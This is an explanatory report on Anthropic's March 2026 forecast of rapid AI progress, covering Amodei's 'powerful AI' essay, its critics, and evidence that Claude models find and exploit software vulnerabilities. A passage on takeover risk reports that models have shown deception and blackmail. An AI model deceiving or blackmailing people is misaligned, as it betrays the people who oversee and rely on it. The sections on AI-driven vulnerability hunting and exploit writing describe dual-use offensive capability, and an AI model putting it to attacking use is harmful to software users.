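# Anthropic's March 2026 prediction of far more dramatic AI progress within two years

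## What Anthropic claimed in March 2026

Anthropic is an American AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, and it makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, which legally has to weigh the public good alongside shareholders' returns, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, as Linford reported in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (2026).

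On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute. Most of the announcement, *Introducing The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), covers the unit's purpose and staff. In a short passage near the top, Anthropic predicted "far more dramatic progress" in AI within two years and wrote that extremely powerful AI was coming much sooner than many people think.

### The Institute and its staff

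Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. He worked as a technology journalist and then as policy director of OpenAI, and he writes an AI newsletter with more than 100,000 readers, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU.

Anthropic built the Institute from three existing research teams. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as Claude Fable 5.2 was when Anthropic released it in November 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported that, shortly before the Institute's launch, the Red Team used Claude to scan the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities and then tested whether the model could work out by itself how to exploit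 them.

The Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI. In February 2026 it published a study of when and why workers let agents act on their own. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, an agent fixing a bug opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Economic Research, the remaining team, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the business activities that customers automate with Claude.

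Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the Institute opened with about 30 people and that Clark expected that number to double every year. The founding hires were Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, for work on AI and the rule of law; Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia; and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Anthropic also mentioned early work on forecasting AI progress.

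Anthropic pointed out that the Institute has information that only the builders of frontier models possess. That is an advantage in forecasting, but it also means that outsiders can check only part of the basis for the forecast. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the prediction. Days earlier it had sued the US government for labelling it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue or more, and it was reportedly planning to list its shares that year. Clark told Field that Anthropic had always seen its safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". Predicting that a product will soon be far more capable helps a company sell it, so evidence from outside Anthropic should count for more, though none of this makes the prediction wrong.

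### The argument in four steps

The passage is five sentences long. Laid out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Anthropic's models can already find severe security vulnerabilities and handle many kinds of real work, and they have begun to "accelerate the pace of AI development itself".
2. "We predict that far more dramatic progress will follow in the next two years."
3. The reason is that AI development is accelerating: "the improvements we make are compounding over time".
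4. "Because of this", extremely powerful AI, of the kind that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is "coming far sooner than many think".

Amodei's essay describes AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of fast copies.

The support for these steps is uneven. Anthropic attached links to the passage, and their order suggests which claim each one backs. Three posts on security research seem to go with the claim about vulnerabilities. A study of agent autonomy and the Economic Index go with the claim about real work, and a report on how AI is changing work inside Anthropic goes with the claim about AI development. The remaining links lead to essays by Amodei. The whole forecast depends on compounding, but that claim seems to have no research link. Anthropic introduced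 it as one of its "core convictions".

Anthropic wrote that it took two years to release its first commercial model and three more to reach the abilities in step 1. The two periods end at different milestones, and there is no common unit for measuring the progress made in each, so comparing them doesn't show whether progress was faster in the second.

It is also unclear what kind of compounding Anthropic had in mind. Improvements might build on one another at a steady rate, which would be enough to make the next two years more dramatic than the last five. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 32 in five years, a gain of 31, and from 32 to 128 in the next two, a gain of 96. Alternatively, better models might do part of the research that produces their successors, in which case the growth rate itself could rise. The claim that AI has begun to speed up AI development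 hints at this second possibility, as does the word "accelerating".

Step 4 needs the further premise that the AI in Amodei's essay was not too far beyond Anthropic's models of March 2026 for rapid progress to bring it close. Anthropic gave no estimate of that distance.

### What the wording leaves open

Anthropic gave no measure of "dramatic" and did not specify the comparison. If it meant more progress in two years than in the previous five, the average pace would have to be more than 2.5 times as fast as before. If it meant more than in only the three years after the first commercial model, the pace would have to be more than 1.5 times as fast. The word "far" raises both thresholds by an unspecified amount. Both calculations also assume that progress can be added up on a scale, which the announcement doesn't provide.

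The March prediction also has no probability attached. Two months later, Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. That forecast is much more useful because it has an event, a date and a number. People can check in January 2029 whether it came true, and they can score Clark's record if there are enough forecasts like it. A supporter and a sceptic could look at the same models in 2028 and disagree about whether the March prediction had come true.

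The two-year deadline, 11 March 2028, applies only to "far more dramatic progress". Anthropic did not write that powerful AI would arrive by then, so its arrival in 2029 would not contradict the announcement. The phrase "far sooner than many think" sets no deadline and is very easy to satisfy, because plenty of people expect such AI late or never. In conversation, Clark told Field that powerful AI would arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027, but that date does not appear in the announcement.

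### How the press reported the prediction

Early coverage blurred several of these distinctions. Business Today (2026) quoted the forecast word for word on the day, but paraphrased it as "major breakthroughs", a different and somewhat stronger idea than progress. A day later, Firstpost's *Anthropic launches institute to study AI's societal risks* (2026) combined the forecast and the conclusion, reporting that over the next two years AI could advance far faster than many anticipate. Anthropic had mentioned the two-year period in one sentence and compared its view with other people's expectations in another.

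Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, changed a few words inside the quotation marks without distorting the meaning. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) changed "will follow" to "could arrive". This makes the claim much weaker, because almost any outcome is consistent with a statement that something could happen.

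Other outlets passed over the prediction. Most reporters focused on Anthropic's reorganisation during its fight with the government. SiliconANGLE wrote about the three teams. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* covered the staff and the lawsuit, and Field concentrated on the dispute with the Pentagon, the money and Clark's timeline.

### The questions about society

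Anthropic followed the prediction with questions introduced by the words "If this is right". It asked how powerful AI will reshape jobs and economies, what opportunities it will offer to make society more resilient, and which threats it will magnify or create. It also asked what "values" AI systems express and how society should help companies choose the appropriate ones. Finally, it asked who should be told if recursive self-improvement begins, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without human direction, and how such systems should be governed.

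In May 2026, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) turned these questions into a research agenda with four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in real use, and AI-driven research and development. Many of the questions became more concrete. Anthropic asked how industries would organise themselves if three people could do what once took 300. It asked whether a crisis involving AI would call for something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, perhaps between a company and a state. It also asked how a laboratory's leaders, its board and a government would rehearse for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up in AI progress.

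In its May agenda, Anthropic wrote that policymakers will need to know whether AI progress is getting faster or slower, and whether research on AI "might start to see a compounding return". In March, compounding improvements had been a core conviction. The two statements can both be true if the March one concerned improvements of every kind and the May one concerned only the research that AI does on AI. Even so, in May Anthropic left open whether the more powerful form of compounding would begin. It also promised to publish more detail on how much AI tools had sped up its own work, which is the sort of figure the March passage lacked.

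### Units for measuring progress

Testing the prediction requires a scale, and the usual starting point is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A programming benchmark might contain 500 problems, each with automatic tests. If one model solves 300 and its successor solves 400, the successor is better at that kind of problem.

Scores become harder to interpret near the top of the scale. If the five best models all score between 94% and 96%, the differences may be due to chance. Researchers call this saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart. That study covered 60 widely used text benchmarks, and nearly half showed signs of saturation, according to the summary in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Saturation can be good news, since a model that masters a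 valid benchmark has in a sense solved the task. But a saturated benchmark can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds it, and harder tasks take so long to write and check that it is difficult to produce new benchmarks as fast as new models appear.

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train a model, run it or test research ideas, is easier to count. The compute behind AI has grown exponentially since 2012, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. It is also scarce enough that teams compete over it. Clark told Field that, apart from the initial training of frontier models, Anthropic allocates its compute each week according to what seems most important. But compute is an input, and a developer can double it and get only a slightly better model, or get a much better one from the same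 amount by improving the method.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, uses a scale that should last longer than a percentage score. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

- METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
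- An agent attempts each task six times.
- METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

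The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's day, because the tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week. Agents do worse on messier work.

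Even this scale is reaching its limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the organisation's newly enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". By May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours (two working days) was unreliable. The prediction still had 22 months to run.

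## What "powerful AI" means in Machines of Loving Grace

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, describes a world in which everything goes right with AI. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. He calls the essay a set of educated guesses and expects to get many details wrong. The opening definition of "powerful AI" is more careful than the predictions that follow.

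### Six properties

Amodei has in mind an AI model, probably similar in form to the language models of 2024, with six properties.

The first is intelligence. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. The comparison is a rough guide rather than a test, since there is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics. The model could also fall short in some fields, because the definition only requires "most".

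Amodei's powerful AI can also use every interface available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. It has to do all this better than the most capable people in the world, so a model that can prove theorems but can't reliably order materials doesn't meet the definition.

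The model also works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a smart employee. Amodei doesn't specify whether he means the time a person would need or the time the model would need. A model working at 10 to 100 times human speed would finish a person's 40-hour week in 24 minutes to four hours. If it ran for a week without stopping, it would do roughly one to eight years of a person's full-time work. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a horizon of one week would meet Amodei's description only if he means the time a person would need.

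The model has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new robots for itself.

After training a powerful AI, the developer can use the same computers to run millions of copies of it, each reading and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based this speed estimate on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A copy may still have to wait for slower things, such as a website or a cell culture.

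Finally, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues would, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

A model must have all six properties at once to count as powerful AI, so a single slow copy of a brilliant model would not qualify. Amodei sums up the six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition word for word and suggested imagining 50 million such geniuses. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, discusses this image as part of the mythology AI companies use to market themselves. That may be fair, but the six properties are more specific than most marketing, and people can check a model against them.

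### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what such AI would do. One is that it would transform the world within days, as intelligence builds on itself and solves every problem. The other is that it would add very little, because real-world data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress.

To find a position in between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. For example, another pilot adds a lot to an air force with spare planes but almost nothing to one without them. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

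That depends on what else the task needs. He lists five factors that can hold it up:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells can take days or weeks to grow in a laboratory, however clever the biologist is.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in some forecast grew tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would buy only three more weeks.
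- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power works, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fear have kept its impact small.
- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

Several of these constraints loosen with time. For example, AI could invent experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals, or speed up the building of a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can do heavily at first and less later, although physical laws don't change. This reasoning doesn't produce a number, so he has to estimate field by field, which he does in most detail for biology.

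### The case for biology

Amodei describes powerful AI in biology as a virtual biologist that chooses the experiments, gets robots or people to run them, and invents new methods. He used to work in biology, and he thinks many biologists wrongly picture AI as software for analysing the data they already have.

In his account, a tiny number of discoveries drives more than half of all progress in biology. They arrive at a rate of about one a year, and many are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. CRISPR, for example, lets scientists edit genes, and CAR-T therapy reprogrammes immune cells to attack cancer. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He gives four reasons:

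- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Scientists could often have made them years earlier. By his account, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- Many began as scrappy projects or afterthoughts, so money doesn't seem to have been the main limit.
- Many, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.

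The rate of discovery would rise from one a year to ten. Over 5 to 10 years, that adds up to 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

The arithmetic works only if the rest of biology speeds up as much as the big discoveries do. If the big discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, total progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth instead of 100. Amodei answers that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

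The evidence for the tenfold figure is a few anecdotes, and the one about CRISPR supports it less than it appears to. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. Gene editing followed about five years later, so researchers spent much of the 25-year delay finding out what CRISPR was. Smarter researchers might have worked that out sooner, but they would still have needed data and laboratory work.

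Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed. The difference is that a single year is too short for some series of experiments. If a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments and each takes six months, it will take at least two and a half years. But with enough laboratories, a thousand teams could each run their own five rounds in that time.

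Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem like the obvious obstacle, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and detecting such a small benefit takes a huge study. Drugs with large effects can be approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. He allows about a year for each drug.

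On this basis he predicts that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, cure most genetic disease, and prevent Alzheimer's. His boldest prediction is a human lifespan of 150 years. He argues that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, so a compressed 21st century might double it again. This is the weakest of his arguments because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He also concedes that it may not be possible to tell within 5 to 10 years whether it has worked.

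### The other four areas

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience and reaches a similar conclusion, that most mental illness could be cured or prevented. He adds that researchers may also learn about the brain from AI itself, since they can experiment on artificial neural networks without cutting into an animal.

He is less confident about poverty, because economies are complicated and people can refuse good advice. He thinks about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's income per person at the time he wrote in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the region's income per person would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, so catching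 up would take the full decade, or longer if the population kept growing.

Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy. It could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente", in which democracies work together to get powerful AI first, deny rivals the chips they need, and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them.

The last area is work and meaning. Amodei expects people to stay useful for a while, because when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. He thinks that in the long run AI will be so capable and cheap that society will need a different economic system. He suggests a universal basic income might be a small part of it and says he doesn't know the rest.

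### Two clocks

The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. Amodei deliberately set aside the question of when that will be, saying only that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The arrival date therefore doesn't affect whether his forecast for biology is right, only when the compressed century would end. It would end between 2033 and 2038 if powerful AI arrived in 2028, and between 2045 and 2050 if it arrived in 2040.

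Readers often confuse the wait for powerful AI with the 5 to 10 years of progress that would follow it. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei as arguing that the world is about to see the 21st century compressed into a few years, which leaves out the wait. Amodei made the mistake easier by writing that all the advances in medicine might come "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline, a figure that adds a wait of about two years to the 5 to 10.

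Anthropic's March 2026 announcement borrowed the essay's description of powerful AI and some of its hopes, including radical benefits for science and economic development. It didn't repeat the six properties, and its phrase "like the kind" could cover a model that has only five of them.

The March 2026 prediction introduced the two-year period and based it mainly on the speed-up in AI development. In 2024 Amodei had dealt with self-improvement in a footnote, where he wrote that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. The two positions are compatible, because the footnote is about how fast science outside AI can move. AI could improve very quickly while cells in a dish kept dividing at their usual speed. So the March prediction could come true even if little of the compressed century's medical progress does.

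### Does the essay understate the bottlenecks?

The most detailed criticism concerns clinical trials. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei conflates the chance that a drug works with the time needed to find out whether it does.

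Teslo uses osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, to test whether good drug candidates make trials quick and cheap. Scientists have an unusually good animal model for the disease, and about 84% of its large final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

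Amodei's point about large effects answers part of this. Suppose two in every hundred untreated patients break a bone each year. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, about 20 untreated patients would break a bone. A drug that prevented a third of fractures would leave about 13 in the treated group, and that difference could easily be due to chance. If the drug prevented nearly all fractures, the difference would be clear. But new drugs usually have to beat existing treatments, which makes the difference smaller, and side effects take time to appear. A better drug also helps much less in ageing trials, where researchers may have to follow patients for decades.

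Teslo also describes a circular problem, in which AI needs rich data from human patients to design drugs that almost always work, but those data come from trials. She suggests measuring early biological signs in place of final outcomes, but qualifying bone density as such a measure took 12 years. If she is right, AI will bring faster progress on diseases where treatments show results quickly, such as some cancers, and much slower progress on ageing.

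Earlier stages of research have bottlenecks too. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, agrees with Amodei about what slows biology down but thinks better experiments have to come first. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells can take a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One laboratory's project kept failing for six months before the team found a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, attributes the problem to instruments. Existing tools can be fast, measure many things at once or keep the cell alive, but none does all three. The best method for studying a cell in detail kills it and gives a single snapshot.

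Amodei would agree that biology needs new instruments, since many of the great discoveries on his list are instruments. He expects AI to invent new ones. The disagreement is over how much of that work is having the idea and how much is building, testing and debugging the instrument.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to calculate a limit on the gain. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the total speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). When 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, even infinitely fast routine work gives only a tenfold gain. This is consistent with Amodei's 5 to 10 years, as the paper says, but only if routine work becomes infinitely fast. If it becomes ten times faster, which the paper considers plausible, the total gain is about 5.3 and a century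 of progress takes 19 years.

The 10% is an assumption, and Amodei wouldn't accept that the insights stay at human speed. A model that thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person can get through a series of ideas sooner, at least until the next idea needs an experiment. Adding more copies doesn't help when each idea depends on the one before it.

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that current methods will give AI such insights. He predicted that they would produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He agrees with Amodei that rare breakthroughs account for most scientific progress, but he thinks they come from asking questions that nobody else has asked, while developers train and test models on questions with known answers. He told Fortune that models are "very bad at asking great questions". Like Amodei, he uses CRISPR as an example,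 because someone had to ask whether a bacterial defence could be a tool for something else.

He made these comments in 2025, about much weaker models. Even then he expected AI to produce more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians, but he didn't think such proofs would count as paradigm shifts, so new theorems don't settle whether AI can produce one. In September 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) described a closer test. Anthropic's researchers used about 950 Claude agents to search a DNA database, and the agents found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Nobody at the company knew what it did. CRISPR research was at roughly the same stage in 1987, before the question that interests Wolf had come up.

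*To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026) makes a similar distinction. If AI stayed broadly as it is now, it might speed up some tasks in biology tenfold or a hundredfold, but experiment design and conceptual understanding only a bit. Both objections are about how long powerful AI will take to arrive. A model without original ideas wouldn't be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so it wouldn't be powerful AI, and the 5 to 10 years wouldn't have begun.

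### Does it understate speed or danger?

Other critics think Amodei left out the biggest changes. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. It therefore expects most of the gains to come from AI doing ordinary work across the economy, with growth perhaps ten or more times as fast as today.

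Epoch AI also expects this to happen before AI takes over science. It judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. That is a good argument against expecting a pure reasoning machine to replace scientists, but Amodei's definition already includes running laboratories through robots and people. The objection is stronger on the economy, because he wrote far more about curing disease than about growth, though he might reply that ending cancer is worth more than it adds to GDP.

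Amodei expected a few readers to find his predictions tame, and told them to "touch grass". He added that the pace he described was probably close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence, which is a reason to hope for that pace rather than to expect it. His better answer is the list of factors that limit progress however intelligent AI becomes. By January 2026 he sounded less restrained about AI itself, writing that extrapolating from past progress probably underestimated future progress because AI was already speeding up the work on its successors.

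The objection about danger is more serious. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente as a "suicide race". He argues that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either finishes, because companies are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that China would respond to a Western race by racing too, and that both would cut corners on safety. He proposes that countries develop controllable AI tools, but hold back anything more general until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees, as jet engine makers do.

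Amodei's 2024 essay mostly sets aside the risk of AI taking over, since it describes a world in which everything has gone right. He discussed that risk at length in January 2026. He accepts that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He denies that training inevitably makes AI seek power, and he thinks people who believe this have mistaken a vague argument for a proof. But he also writes that models are unpredictable and hard to control, and have already shown deception and blackmail. He concludes that the risk is real and that the odds of overcoming it are good if people act decisively and carefully.

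Tegmark's argument holds even if disaster isn't inevitable, as long as powerful AI will probably arrive before anyone can control it, and racing makes that more likely. Amodei's case for the entente depends on his fear of an autocracy building powerful AI first, which he calls "too terrible to contemplate". Someone who thinks loss of control is the more likely disaster will side with Tegmark.

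## The claim that models can find severe security flaws

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do things its makers never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 100-character name and then copy in whatever the user types. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls what is written there may be able to crash the program or take it over. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability in this way.

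A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. Severity depends on how much harm an attacker could do and how easily. Many organisations score it from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 7 to 8.9 is high and 9 or above is critical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has its own ratings.

Finding severe vulnerabilities is probably the easiest to check of the three abilities that Anthropic claimed for models in March 2026, because other people can test whether a flaw exists.

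### How a model searches for flaws

Security teams have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers rarely find flaws that appear only after one specific sequence of events. A language model can run a fuzzer and also read the code.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described how Anthropic organises the search:

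1. The researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. The model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Each agent takes a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. In the end it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with a demonstration.
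4. Another agent reads each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.
5. Human experts check the most serious findings before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers.

The agents receive little instruction beyond a request to find a vulnerability. Most of the published findings are memory errors like the overflow above, partly because they are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects when a program touches memory that it shouldn't, so nobody has to rely on the model's own report. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a missing password check, are harder to confirm because the program keeps running normally. The results for memory errors are therefore unusually trustworthy, but they may not apply to other kinds of flaw.

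### The evidence in March 2026

Anthropic had two main pieces of evidence, both from Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave the model the latest versions of open-source programs, along with debuggers and fuzzers but no advice on using them. They reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some decades old. Anthropic's security researchers checked the first findings by hand, and outside researchers helped as the number grew.

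One flaw was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Fuzzing and reading the code had turned up nothing, so Claude searched the record of past changes, found an earlier security fix, and then found another place in the code with the same mistake. Another flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Its code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. Claude understood the compression method well enough to construct an exception.

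Anthropic named only three of the affected programs, so outsiders could check very little of this. A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) traced what appeared to be the fixes for all three flaws. None of the flaws had a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, and the Ghostscript fix wasn't yet in a released version.

The Firefox study is stronger evidence because Mozilla judged the results. Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to rediscover old Firefox vulnerabilities. It found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the team asked it to find new flaws in the current version. It reported one after 20 minutes. While the researchers were confirming and submitting that flaw, the model found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla soon asked the researchers to send everything in bulk.

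Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs and classed 22 of them as security flaws, as reported in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to Vulners' *Anthropic Finds 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities Using Claude Opus 4.6 AI Model*.

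Anthropic pointed out that 14 is almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025. That implies a total of slightly more than 70, or about 1.4 a week, while Claude found seven a week. The fivefold difference may exaggerate the lasting gain, because any new method starts with a backlog of flaws that old methods missed.

The model was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits, and only two worked. Those two worked only in a test version of the browser without its sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits the damage a malicious page can do. In March Anthropic claimed only that its models could find severe flaws, and the evidence supported that.

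### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, less than four weeks after the prediction, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Opus 4.6.

Carlini and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each case from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this, and the researchers attribute the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A fairly ordinary advance in general ability can apparently take a particular skill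 from almost useless to reliable.

The timing makes this less impressive as a successful forecast. Carlini and colleagues described a month of testing, which must have begun around the time of the March announcement, so Anthropic may already have known that a large jump in this area was coming.

The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

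A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had gone undetected through 16 years of fuzzing and human review. The code used a certain number to mean "empty", and nothing stopped an unusual video from using the same number for real content. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn this flaw into a working exploit, so the difficulty of finding it doesn't show that it would be of much use to an attacker.

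The UK government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The biggest gains were on simulated attacks with many steps. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

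A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the model had apparently gained new abilities. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some of the early tests used an earlier internal version, while the stronger version was the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. The difference between the two results therefore does not reflect a month of progress.

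Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one score. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Weaker models were catching up too. The security company Forescout found that half the models it tested could write working exploits by themselves, and that the two most capable were Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

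Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August the signatories of a letter backed by OpenAI and Anthropic predicted that people would use AI models to carry out more frequent and complicated cyber attacks in the months ahead. OpenAI had said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent a hack on Hugging Face.

### Project Glasswing and the patching bottleneck

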